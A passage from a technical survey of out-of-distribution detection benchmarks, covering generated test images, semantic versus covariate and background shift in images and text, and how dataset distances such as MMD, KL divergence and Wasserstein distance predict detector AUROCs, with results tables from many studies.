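This measure approximates mutual information. Suppose there are two classifiers and two classes. If both classifiers give each class a probability of 0.5, the entropy of their average prediction and the average of their entropies are both 0.69. The measure is then 0, because the image is equally ambiguous to both classifiers. If one classifier gives the first class a probability of 1 and the other gives the second class a probability of 1, the average prediction is still 0.5 for each class, but each classifier's own entropy is 0, so the measure is 0.69.

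The measure fails when the classifiers all make the same mistake. If every member of the ensemble confidently classifies a viceroy butterfly as a monarch, the viceroy counts as semantically identical to the ID data.

Mukhoti and colleagues then generate the test images, so they need no outside dataset:

1. For near-OOD images, they train a generator to turn random noise into images. The training rewards a low LPIPS distance from ID images and high disagreement in the ensemble.
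2. For shifted images, they train another generator to alter existing ID images. The training rewards a high LPIPS distance from the original and low disagreement.
3. They discard images with too little disagreement, which may be ID, or too much, which may be too dissimilar. For ImageNet, they keep values from 0.4 to 0.8.

In both cases, a second network tries to tell the generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic output.

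In a check on CIFAR-10, a separate ensemble gave most of the shifted images their original labels, but it did not do this for the near-OOD images. Measured by FID, the near-OOD images were slightly closer to CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-100 is, and much closer than images of house numbers are.

The table shows some of their AUROCs with ImageNet as ID data. The ensemble detector averages the outputs of five networks of the same type and uses the entropy of the average.

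| Network | Detector | OpenImage-O | Textures | ImageNet-O | Species | Generated near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | Maximum softmax probability | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| ViT-L/16 | Energy | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| ViT-L/16 | Ensemble | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-50 | Maximum softmax probability | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-50 | Energy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
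| ResNet-50 | Ensemble | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For the vision transformer, the generated images were clearly harder than three of the four conventional sets. Species, a set of real photographs, was harder than the generated images, as Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge. They report no other exceptions, but their full results contain five more, all on convolutional networks, where the generated images were slightly easier than ImageNet-O. The ResNet-50 results deserve less weight because the AUROCs on textures are far below those that Long and colleagues (2026) found with the same type of network.

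On each network, the detectors rank in the same order on all five test sets. This consistency does not justify Mukhoti and colleagues' conclusion that researchers may not need an OOD dataset to evaluate a detector. Nearly all their detectors work from the classifier's outputs, so their performance could be expected to rise and fall together. The conclusion also assumes that the conventional test sets predict real-world performance, which their own complaint called into question.

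It is also doubtful whether the near-OOD images show new classes. Mukhoti and colleagues observe that these images contain patches of ID objects in an odd order, which makes them unrecognisable. Scrambling a picture of a dog, for example, doesn't turn it into a picture of an unknown animal.

Calibration error is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Across four vision transformers, it was 2% to 4% on ordinary ImageNet images, 15% to 18% on sketches and 23% to 29% on the shifted images. The error on the shifted images is high partly because the generator was trained to make changes that leave classifiers confident.

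### Grading photographs on both scales

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, graded real photographs on separate scales for semantic and covariate shift. They took features from CLIP, a network that places images and matching captions close together. They multiplied each feature vector by a rotation matrix, which loses no information, then treated the first half of the result as meaning and the second half as appearance.

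They learn the matrix from text alone, aiming to place descriptions of the same object in different styles close together in the first half, and descriptions of different objects in the same style close together in the second. Because CLIP aligns text with images, they can also apply the matrix to photographs. The semantic shift of a photograph is the distance from its first half to that of the nearest ImageNet photograph, and the covariate shift is the same distance for the second half. Dividing each scale into eight levels gives a grid of 64 test sets.

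For most detectors, AUROC was nearly 0.40 higher at the largest semantic shift than at the smallest. Each level of semantic shift raised the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC by about 0.07 on average, while each level of covariate shift lowered it by about 0.02. GradNorm, the gradient-based detector, gained only about 0.01 per level of semantic shift.

The photographs contained few drastic changes of style, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that detectors respond more to covariate shift. When Long and colleagues (2024) generated images in styles such as paper cut-outs, the AUROC of many detectors rose with covariate shift. A moderate change in appearance apparently makes a new class harder to recognise as new, while an extreme change makes an image look unfamiliar whatever its class. The levels of semantic and covariate shift also have no common unit, so their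 effects per level aren't directly comparable.

### Sorting classes by meaning

Datasets with different names may show many of the same things. *ClusterMine* (2025), a paper on detectors that use concepts from text, cites an estimate that almost 60% of the Places test set overlaps in meaning with ImageNet.

*Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) handled such overlap class by class. Its ID data were Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, and most of its OOD images came from ImageNet. If a scene classifier labels an ImageNet "alp" image as "mountain", or a "mountain tent" image as "campsite", the answer is acceptable, but the usual test would still treat both images as OOD because they come from another dataset.

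Two methods were used to decide which ImageNet classes count as ID. The automatic method uses WordNet, a database of words linked by meaning, and averages three similarity measures based on the path between two concepts. A class counts as ID if its similarity to the Places365 classes reaches a threshold, and three thresholds were tested. In the manual method, a class counts as ID if it appears in Places365 or shows an object typical of a Places365 scene.

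The table shows AUROCs for three detectors. Maximum logit uses the classifier's largest raw output, and OODL trains a separate one-class model on the features of one layer.

| Sorting method | ImageNet classes counted as ID | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | OODL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By dataset, without shared classes | 0 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| WordNet, strictest threshold | 56 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
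| WordNet, middle threshold | 90 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| WordNet, loosest threshold | 140 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| By hand, first version | 356 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| By hand, second version | 356 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

OODL has the highest AUROC with the WordNet sorting and the lowest of these three with the manual sorting. By FPR95, however, maximum logit is slightly better than OODL with every sorting method in the table.

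Besides changing the sorting, the manual versions add images from SUN397, another collection of scenes, to both the ID and the OOD data. The two versions differ only in how they sort those scenes. Recalcati and colleagues also suspect that some manual labels make the network's biased predictions look good. The classifier assigns most dogs to "veterinarian office" or "kennel" whatever the background, and if the person labelling also accepts dogs as typical of those scenes, a poor prediction counts as a good one. WordNet avoids that bias but misses many links between objects and the places where they belong.

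These results show that measured performance depends on how researchers define a new class, but they don't show which definition is best. All of these tests are also much harder than the conventional one with house numbers as OOD data, where the same three detectors had AUROCs of 0.95 to nearly 1.00.

### Semantic and background shift in text

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, drew a similar distinction for text. Semantic features, such as "best" or "beautifully" when classifying reviews as positive or negative, help predict the label. Background features, such as "movie" in film reviews and "book" in book reviews, don't depend on the label. A change in the background features is a background shift, the textual counterpart of covariate shift.

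They compared two families of detectors. Calibration methods use a classifier's confidence, here the maximum softmax probability. Density estimation methods use the probability of the text itself. A language model predicts each word, or piece of a word, from those before it, and the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_T$ that it gave to the $T$ pieces that actually occur:

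$$s(x) = \sqrt[T]{q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T}$$

For three pieces with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.22. A low score suggests that the text is OOD. (This is the inverse of perplexity as usually defined.)

A short derivation explains why the two families should differ. Let $s$ be the semantic features of a text, $b$ its background features and $y$ its label. If the two sets of features are independent, Bayes' rule gives

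$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(b \mid y)\,p(s \mid y)\,p(y) \propto p(s \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The background cancels out because $p(b \mid y)$ is the same for every label. A perfect classifier's confidence therefore can't be used to detect a background shift, for much the same reason that a classifier's outputs can't be used to detect a shift outside the semantic difference space. A density estimate covers all the features, so it can detect a shift in either background or meaning, but irrelevant background variation can mask a change in meaning.

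Arora and colleagues tested this on 14 dataset pairs, two with semantic shift and 12 with background shift. The table shows AUROCs for five of them.

| Shift | ID data | OOD data | Density estimation | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Five news categories | Other news categories | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Semantic | Four Wikipedia classes | Ten other classes | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Background | SST-2 film reviews | Yelp business reviews | 0.99 | 0.58 |
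| Background | IMDB film reviews | Yelp business reviews | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Background | MNLI sentence pairs | RTE sentence pairs | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Calibration did better on both semantic pairs, and density estimation did better on 11 of the 12 background pairs. The exception is the last row, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With only two pairs, the evidence for semantic shift is limited. The two methods also used different language models, and a larger classifier closed the gap on the one background pair where Arora and colleagues tried it.

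A low AUROC under background shift isn't necessarily a fault in the detector. The classifier trained on SST-2 got 94% of Yelp reviews right, about the same as on SST-2, so a detector that flagged those reviews would reject inputs that the classifier handles well. Arora and colleagues suggest that in such cases, adapting the model to new domains may be more useful than detecting the shift.

Density estimation also has its own weakness with repetitive text, because language models give high probabilities to repetition. When the OOD examples were MNLI sentence pairs with "and true is true" added five times, its AUROC was 0.20, far worse than chance.

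Some detectors do well under both kinds of shift. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on six dataset pairs for each kind of shift. The nearest-neighbour detector had an average AUROC of 0.97 under semantic shift and 0.92 under background shift. Energy averaged 0.96 and 0.81, and maximum softmax probability 0.93 and 0.82. Energy therefore did better than the simpler maximum softmax probability only under semantic shift, and a benchmark with a different mix of pairs could hide this advantage.

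### Distortions graded by human recognition

LPIPS, CLIP distances and ensemble disagreement all depend on what some network has learned. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) instead grades image distortions by how much they impair human recognition. It uses an existing experiment in which people sorted images into 16 categories under 65 distortion conditions, such as blur, noise or low contrast at various strengths.

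For each condition, they convert every participant's accuracy $a$ to a logit, $\ln(a/(1-a))$, and compare the average with that for undistorted images:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar l_{\text{distorted}} - \bar l_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}}$$

The average logit for undistorted images is 2.14 (about 89% accuracy), and the standard deviation $s$ is 0.28. If a distortion lowers the average logit to 1.39 (80% accuracy), the score is −2.7. If the average logit falls to 0 (50% accuracy), the score is −7.6.

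Xu and colleagues used statistical clustering to divide the scores into four groups, which they call reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. In the extreme group, people did no better than chance. The scale makes very different distortions comparable. For instance, people find a certain level of blurring about as hard as a certain level of a filter that keeps only fine detail.

Pooling near-OOD and far-OOD images can hide real differences between models. The errors of convolutional networks were more human-like than those of vision transformers on near-OOD images, but less human-like on far-OOD images.

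The scale has limits as a measure for OOD detection. Each condition had only four participants, and what is hard for people may not be hard for a network. More importantly, the scale covers only distorted images of known classes. A sharp photograph of an animal outside the 16 categories can't be placed on it, because participants would have no correct answer to choose.

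## How well distance predicts detection scores

If a dataset distance captures what makes a test easy, a detector should have a higher AUROC on OOD sets that lie farther from the ID data. The fairest check keeps the ID data, the network and the detector fixed and changes only the OOD set. Some of the experiments below do this, but others measure a different distance, such as the one from a detector's training outliers to the OOD set, where a small value may mean better detection.

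### More distant photographs were easier for ODIN

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced the detector ODIN, which outperformed maximum softmax probability by a wide margin at the time. One of ODIN's two changes to that detector is to divide every logit by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax function. At $T = 1000$, all the probabilities are nearly equal, and the ranking of images depends on how far the top logit is above the average of the others. For example, logits of 10, 8 and 0 give a top probability of 0.88 at $T = 1$, while logits of 4, 1 and 0 give 0.94. At $T = 1000$ the order reverses, because the top logit exceeds the average of the others by 6 in the first case and by 3.5 in the second. This helps with ID images such as dogs, whose top logit may be close to the one for "cat" but far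 above the rest.

ODIN also shifts every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability, $S_{\text{top}}$:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\text{top}}(x; T)\big)$$

ID images tend to respond more strongly to this than OOD images, which widens the gap between their scores.

To see whether distance matters, Liang and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, a DenseNet and a Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-100. They made two test sets each from Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, a collection of scenes, one by shrinking every photograph to CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels and the other by cutting out a patch of that size. A fifth set, iSUN, contains shrunken photographs of scenes. They computed the Gaussian MMD between each set and CIFAR-100, apparently on raw pixels.

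With the DenseNet, ODIN detected the cropped version of Tiny ImageNet better than the shrunken one, with an AUROC of 97.1% versus 90.7% and an FPR95 of 17% versus 44%. The cropped version also had the larger MMD, 0.41 versus 0.088. Both versions come from the same photographs and differ only in how Liang and colleagues prepared them. They suggest that a cropped patch contains only local detail, whereas a shrunken photograph shows a whole scene or object, as CIFAR images do.

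For a harder test, they randomly split CIFAR-100 into 80 training classes and 20 OOD classes, then retrained both networks. The table shows the AUROCs for all six OOD sets, in order of MMD.

| OOD data | MMD from the 80 classes | ODIN, DenseNet | ODIN, Wide ResNet | Maximum softmax, DenseNet | Maximum softmax, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 0.43 | 0.962 | 0.929 | 0.846 | 0.820 |
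| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 0.40 | 0.962 | 0.919 | 0.834 | 0.831 |
| LSUN, shrunken | 0.120 | 0.918 | 0.901 | 0.775 | 0.788 |
| iSUN, shrunken | 0.116 | 0.905 | 0.894 | 0.761 | 0.783 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunken | 0.095 | 0.917 | 0.892 | 0.768 | 0.771 |
| The other 20 CIFAR-100 classes | 0.057 | 0.778 | 0.804 | 0.766 | 0.792 |

Liang and colleagues plot FPR95 and detection error, both of which fall as MMD increases. Lower is better for both measures, so more distant sets are easier to detect and MMD correlates positively with AUROC, although they describe MMD as "negatively correlated with the detection performance". The two measures count as one piece of evidence, because detection error is the average of FPR95 and the 5% of ID images that the detector wrongly rejects.

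### How little six test sets can show

On the Wide ResNet, ODIN's AUROC puts the six sets in the same order as MMD does. The sets fall into three groups: two cropped, three shrunken and one from CIFAR-100 itself. The three shrunken sets differ by at most 0.025 in MMD and about 0.01 in AUROC, so most of the agreement comes from getting the groups in the right order. A random order would do that once in 60 tries, so the 1-in-720 chance of matching all six sets overstates the evidence.

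The AUROC of maximum softmax probability follows MMD less closely. Their rank correlation, calculated from the table, is 0.83 on the DenseNet and 0.60 on the Wide ResNet. Neither is significant at the 5% level, which requires about 0.89 with only six points. On the Wide ResNet, the 20 held-out classes were the nearest set, yet they were easier to detect than any of the shrunken photographs. The sharp drop on the held-out classes is specific to ODIN, which improved greatly on maximum softmax probability for the other photographs but barely for these classes.

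Liang and colleagues further complicated the comparison by tuning ODIN's $T$ and $\varepsilon$ separately for each OOD set, using 1,000 of its images. The best temperature was 1,000 for the photographs from other collections but 1 for the held-out classes. Because $\varepsilon$ was also very small for the held-out classes, ODIN was almost the same detector as maximum softmax probability on them. ODIN's settings therefore vary between OOD sets, so the maximum softmax columns, which involve no tuning, are a cleaner test of whether distance predicts detection scores.

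Tuning may not have mattered much, since settings chosen on one OOD set often worked on another when the ID data were CIFAR-10. But the DenseNet's FPR95 on shrunken Tiny ImageNet rose from 7.5% to 14.9% when the tuning was done on cropped LSUN instead of on that same set.

Liang and colleagues also tested images of random noise but did not report an MMD for them. Few people would call noise similar to photographs, but on the DenseNet trained on 80 classes, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of only 0.643 on one kind of noise, lower than on any of the six sets in the table. ODIN's AUROC on the same noise was 0.986.

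### Distance from the training outliers

A detector trained with outlier exposure has already seen some OOD examples, so its score may depend on how similar they are to the OOD test set. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, measured this distance in two ways. Their simpler measure finds the $K$ training outliers nearest to each OOD test image and averages the distances:

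$$\frac{1}{K|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(z(x), a_k(x)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the OOD test set, $z(x)$ is an image's feature vector scaled to length 1, and $a_k(x)$ is the vector of its $k$-th nearest outlier. This measure resembles the coverage distance of Abbasi and colleagues but uses outliers instead of ID images. The other measure is an MMD with a "deep kernel", which compares features from a neural network.

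By both measures, detection got worse as the OOD set got farther from the training outliers, for both small and ImageNet-sized images. This is consistent with ODIN's result, since a detector benefits when OOD data are unlike the ID data and also when they resemble the outliers it trained on.

The distance helps explain why outlier exposure worked so much better on small benchmarks. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and 300,000 random images as outliers, the average AUROC of the maximum logit detector rose from 0.944 to 0.986 over six OOD sets. With ImageNet as ID data, outlier exposure was much less useful:

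| OOD data | No outliers | Places as outliers | YFCC15M web photographs as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, renditions of familiar classes | 0.867 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| New classes, easier group | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.794 |
| New classes, harder group | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.726 |

Wang and colleagues searched the ID images and the outliers together for the nearest neighbours of OOD images. The neighbours came from the outliers in the small benchmarks but not consistently in the large ones, which suggests that the outliers covered the OOD data less well there.

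Comparing small benchmarks with large ones changes the ID data, the networks and the OOD sets along with the outliers, so swapping only the outliers is more informative. On the small benchmarks, YFCC15M did no better than the 300,000 random images, despite being far larger. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that similarity to the test data matters more than quantity, although with only one swap, other differences between the two collections could also explain the result.

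### Machine-written text from unfamiliar models

Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, compared distance with changes in AUROC for detectors of AI-written text. These detectors are supervised classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine text, not OOD detectors. The paper measures how well they perform when a different language model writes the machine text.

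Baidya and colleagues trained five text classifiers on answers by humans and ChatGPT, then tested them on answers by five other language models. They used 200 answers from each model in each of two domains: HC3, which contains questions from several fields, and ELI5, which contains Reddit forum requests for simple explanations. For each new model, they recorded how much lower a classifier's AUROC was than on ChatGPT text.

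They measured how far each model's text lay from ChatGPT's in the feature space of DeBERTa, one of the five networks. They reduced the features to 64 dimensions and fitted a normal distribution to each set of texts. Besides the Wasserstein and Fréchet distances, they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two one-dimensional normal distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_Q^2} + \frac{(\mu_Q - \mu_P)^2}{\sigma_Q^2} - 1 + \ln\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_P^2}\right]$$

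KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. If $P$ and $Q$ are normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, respectively, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| Q)$ is 0.81 and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \| P)$ is 0.32. Baidya and colleagues took the new model's text as $P$ and ChatGPT's as $Q$, so the divergence is large when the new text often falls where ChatGPT's rarely does.

The table shows the rank correlations between each distance and the loss of AUROC.

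| Distance | HC3 correlation | HC3 p-value | ELI5 correlation | ELI5 p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | −0.30 | 0.15 | −0.44 | 0.03 |
| Wasserstein | −0.37 | 0.07 | −0.32 | 0.12 |
| Fréchet | −0.37 | 0.07 | −0.32 | 0.12 |

All the correlations between distance and loss are negative, so losses tended to be smaller on text further from ChatGPT's. Baidya and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that text close to ChatGPT's may confuse the detectors more.

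This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The Fréchet distance here is the Wasserstein distance squared, so the two always give the same ranking and count as one measure. The p-values match those for 25 independent results, one for each pairing of a detector and a language model. But the distance depends only on the language model, and there are only five language models. The one p-value below 0.05 therefore deserves little weight.

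Even the direction of the relationship differs between detectors. On HC3, BERT lost 0.033 and 0.050 on the two nearest language models but at most 0.023 on the three farther ones. DeBERTa scored higher on unfamiliar models than on ChatGPT, but across four of them its advantage shrank steadily as Wasserstein distance increased, from 0.046 to 0.026. Baidya and colleagues had expected this decline with distance.

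The distance also leaves out human text, which detectors must distinguish from machine text. Suppose human text is centred on 0 along some feature and ChatGPT's text on 3. Texts from two new models, centred on 1 and 5, are equally far from ChatGPT's, but the text at 1 is much closer to human writing and probably harder to detect.

For at least one detector, changing the domain had a far larger effect than changing the language model that wrote the text. DeBERTa, trained on HC3, had an AUROC of 0.923 on HC3 text from one of the Qwen models. On ELI5, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.61 for all five models. The correlations can't reflect this drop, because Baidya and colleagues calculated them separately for each domain.

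### Separable data that detectors miss

A network's features can separate two datasets almost perfectly while ordinary detectors fail. The clearest recent evidence comes from *MOOD*, a materials benchmark by Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026). Its networks predict a physical property of a crystal, such as stiffness or refractive index, from the crystal's atoms and their arrangement. The OOD data are groups of crystals that the networks didn't train on, such as oxides or crystals with a cubic structure.

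The researchers combined five properties, four network types and 15 ways of splitting the data, then removed settings with too few OOD examples, leaving 264. They tested 15 unsupervised detectors, which learn only from ID data. Every detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. The best detector, which compares an input with its most similar training example, averaged 0.531 and exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of settings.

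The benchmark's supervised probes reached AUROCs close to 1.0 in some settings. In many of the settings where the probe scored between 0.7 and 1.0, the best detector scored between 0.5 and 0.6. In these settings, only a classifier that had seen both datasets could easily tell them apart.

Such settings were a minority. The linear probe's median was 0.500, so in most settings the features contained little that even a supervised probe could use. Some groups may also not have been very unusual. Highly symmetrical crystals, for instance, often lay near the centre of the training distribution. In several settings they were closer to the average ID crystal than a random sample of ID crystals was, so it would be unreasonable to expect a detector to flag them as out-of-distribution.

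Yu and colleagues also tested directly whether distance predicts separability. They described each crystal by 132 statistics of its chemical elements, such as their average atomic radius, and measured the distance between the ID and OOD averages. This distance, which uses no neural network, had practically no relationship with the probe's AUROC. The fitted slope was 0.000 for the three properties where probes did poorly and −0.030 for the two where they did better.

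Seven of the eight settings with a probe AUROC above 0.97 involved splitting off oxides or halides, and their distances were all small. Yu and colleagues explain that these chemical families matter for the property being predicted, so training would have favored representing them distinctly. However, their distance compares only average composition, and many of the splits concern structure, so a better distance measure might have predicted the detection scores more accurately.

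The model's own errors predicted detection scores better. For each setting, Yu and colleagues divided the network's average prediction error on OOD data by its average error on ID data. In the 153 settings where the OOD error was higher, the logarithm of this ratio accounted for 45% of the variation in the best detector's AUROC. On the fitted line, doubling the ratio goes with an increase of about 0.18 in AUROC. Over all 264 settings, the figures are 27% and about 0.10.

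This relationship has exceptions. In a check that split the data differently, the error in predicting refractive index was 48% higher on OOD crystals, but the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.502 and the nearest-neighbour detector 0.509. Calculating the ratio also requires the true properties of the OOD crystals, so Yu and colleagues present it as a way to understand results afterwards rather than to forecast them.

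### Differences that a model ignores

A distance computed on raw data can be large because of differences that a network removes before it makes a prediction. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) give a clear example from traffic forecasting in *Severe but Harmless*. They study forecast error and don't test OOD detectors, but the same problem can affect a detector that uses a network's features.

The two forecasting models they tested, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, rescale recent traffic readings by their mean and standard deviation, make a forecast, and then reverse the rescaling. If $f$ is such a model and every reading $x$ becomes $ax + b$, with $a > 0$, then

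$$f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b$$

Adding 1,000 to every reading adds 1,000 to the forecast and, apart from rounding, leaves the error unchanged. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new readings is 1,000. This distance grows with the constant added and has no upper limit.

Bishi and colleagues tested the models on nine shifts in three traffic datasets, such as from weekdays to weekends and from peak to off-peak hours. In one dataset, Chronos-2's error rose by 29% on weekends, which had the smallest Wasserstein distance of the three shifts, but fell by 34% in off-peak hours, which had the largest. Across all nine shifts, the rank correlation between distance and the change in error was −0.47 (p = 0.20).

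The rescaling can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was still negative, at −0.56, when Bishi and colleagues computed the distance on the rescaled readings that the models receive. Another cause is that some periods are easier to forecast with any method. The models' loss of skill relative to a simple historical average had a correlation of only 0.02 with distance, so distance was no longer misleading but was still useless for ranking the shifts.

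Bishi and colleagues also cite a study that found correlations above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and forecasting loss across separate datasets. Distances may therefore be more useful for comparing very different datasets than for ranking changes within a single dataset.

### What a symmetric distance cannot explain

A symmetric distance such as MMD stays the same when CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 swap roles, so it can't account for the change in the energy detector's scores. ODIN's AUROC on the DenseNet also changed, from 0.898 with CIFAR-10 as ID data to 0.767 with CIFAR-100. A prediction based only on such a distance would be the same in both cases, and even the best one, halfway between the two scores, would be wrong by about 0.065 each time. That error is as large as the whole difference in scores between cropped and shrunken Tiny ImageNet on the same kind of network.

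This is probably partly because CIFAR-100 is harder to classify. Liang and colleagues found a similar link among individual images. With a threshold that accepts 80% of CIFAR-10 images, the DenseNet correctly classified about 98.5% of the accepted images but only about 82% of the rejected ones.

Detection scores also depend on the network. Cropped Tiny ImageNet has the same MMD from CIFAR-100 whichever network a detector uses, but ODIN's AUROC on it was 0.971 with the DenseNet and 0.908 with the Wide ResNet. An asymmetric measure doesn't necessarily solve these problems. KL divergence was no more convincing than the Wasserstein distance for machine-written text, and CLP appeared to rank the two CIFAR directions in the wrong order.

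Distance predicts detection scores best when the ID data, network and detector stay the same and the OOD sets differ greatly, as with ODIN's cropped photographs and held-out classes. It also predicts them better when it reflects features that the detector uses. Long and colleagues (2024) found that the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC rose steadily with a distance to the nearest ID image. Features suited to the data can also help, as they did when the Fréchet Radiomic Distance ranked medical scans by how well models performed on them. For OOD sets at similar distances, or for a new network, researchers still have to run the detector to find out how well it does.

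## How the difference between datasets changes which detector wins

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) showed that which of the leading detectors of the time performed best depended on the pair of training and OOD datasets. Researchers therefore could not choose a detector on whichever pair was convenient, as they could if a harder OOD set lowered every detector's AUROC by the same amount. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They combined these with seven OOD sets and dropped pairs with overlapping classes, which left 16 pairs.

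### No winner across 16 dataset pairs

Tajwar and colleagues tested maximum softmax probability, ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and their own method, pairwise OOD detection. The pairwise method computes the average squared distance from an image's feature vector to stored examples of each class, and uses the smallest average as the score. Unlike Mahalanobis, it needs no covariance matrix. No detector used OOD examples for training or tuning.

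| Comparison | Pairs won, all training data | Pairs won, 10% of training data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN against maximum softmax | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis against maximum softmax | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis against ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis against pairwise detection | 12 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

With all the training data, Mahalanobis was clearly the strongest of the four detectors, though it lost to each of the others on at least two pairs. A win by 0.001 adds as much to these counts as a win by 0.2.

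With a tenth of the training data, ODIN was the strongest detector. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which takes many images to estimate well. The ID and OOD sources were the same in both columns, so the distance between them cannot explain the reversal.

Results were still inconsistent after the detectors were tuned on OOD examples. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 11 pairs with all the data, but on only 6 with a tenth of the data. However, with a tenth of the data, tuned ODIN beat maximum softmax probability on all 16 pairs, so one detector can consistently beat another when the conditions are narrow enough.

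### Far from the training data, or close to the boundary

Tajwar and colleagues built two toy datasets of points on a plane to show that such reversals are not just a matter of implementation. They compared a detector that uses the maximum softmax probability of a linear classifier with one that uses the distance to the nearest training point. On the first dataset, the distance detector has an AUROC of 100% and the softmax detector 0%. On the second, the distance detector has 32.5% and the softmax detector 100%.

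The geometry explains both results. With two classes, a linear classifier's top probability is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-|t|}}$$

where $t$ is the difference between the two logits. The size of $t$ grows in proportion to a point's distance from the boundary between the classes, whether or not there are any training points nearby. In the first dataset, the OOD points lie far from the training data and also far from the boundary, so the classifier is more confident about them than about any ID point. In the second, they lie close to the boundary, where confidence is low. But a few stray ID points lie there too, and most of the other ID points are spread out, so many OOD points are closer to a training point than ordinary ID points are.

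A one-dimensional example can isolate the effect of moving the OOD data, which the two toy datasets cannot do because their ID data also differ. The training points are −11, −8, −5 and −1 for one class and 1, 5, 8 and 11 for the other, with the boundary at 0. The ID test points are −9.5, −6.5, 6.5 and 9.5, each 1.5 from its nearest training point.

| OOD points | Wasserstein distance from ID test points | Distance to nearest training point | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, nearest point |
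|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| −30 and 30 | 22 | 19 | 0 | 1 |

Here a larger distance changes the winner only because the OOD points move away from the boundary. Suppose there is a second coordinate unrelated to the class, and the OOD points lie 30 units along it, on the boundary. They are very far from the training data, but the classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5, so both detectors separate them perfectly from the in-distribution data. As in the earlier Gaussian example, the direction of the difference matters as well as its size.

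### Grouping OOD sets by distance in CLIP's feature space

Tajwar and colleagues called for research into how dataset statistics relate to each detector's performance, but did not measure distance themselves. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025, revised 2026), Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured the distance from each ID dataset to eight OOD sets, grouped those sets by distance, and ranked detectors within each group. Their ID datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and SuperCIFAR-100, which is CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broader ones.

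They compute four distances from the features of CLIP, the network that matches images with captions:

- **Fréchet distance** between the two sets of feature vectors.
- **KID**, with CLIP features in place of Inception features.
- **Class-centre distance**, the average distance from an OOD image to the nearest average vector of an ID class. The paper defines this both as an angle and as one minus a cosine, but the published values look like angles in radians.
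- **Text distance**, the average of one minus the cosine similarity between an OOD image and the closest ID class name, with each name written into 80 standard prompts.

The first two distances compare whole datasets, while the other two measure how close each OOD image comes to some ID class. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier rescale the four distances so that each has the same spread across the OOD sets. They then divide the sets into near, mid and far groups using k-means clustering, which puts sets with similar values together. The table shows some of the results, with CIFAR-10's own test images as a reference.

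| ID data | Test data | Fréchet | KID | Class-centre | Text | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 0.00 | 0.0000 | 0.63 | 0.72 | ID |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 0.0002 | 0.81 | 0.79 | near |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.0009 | 0.93 | 0.81 | near |
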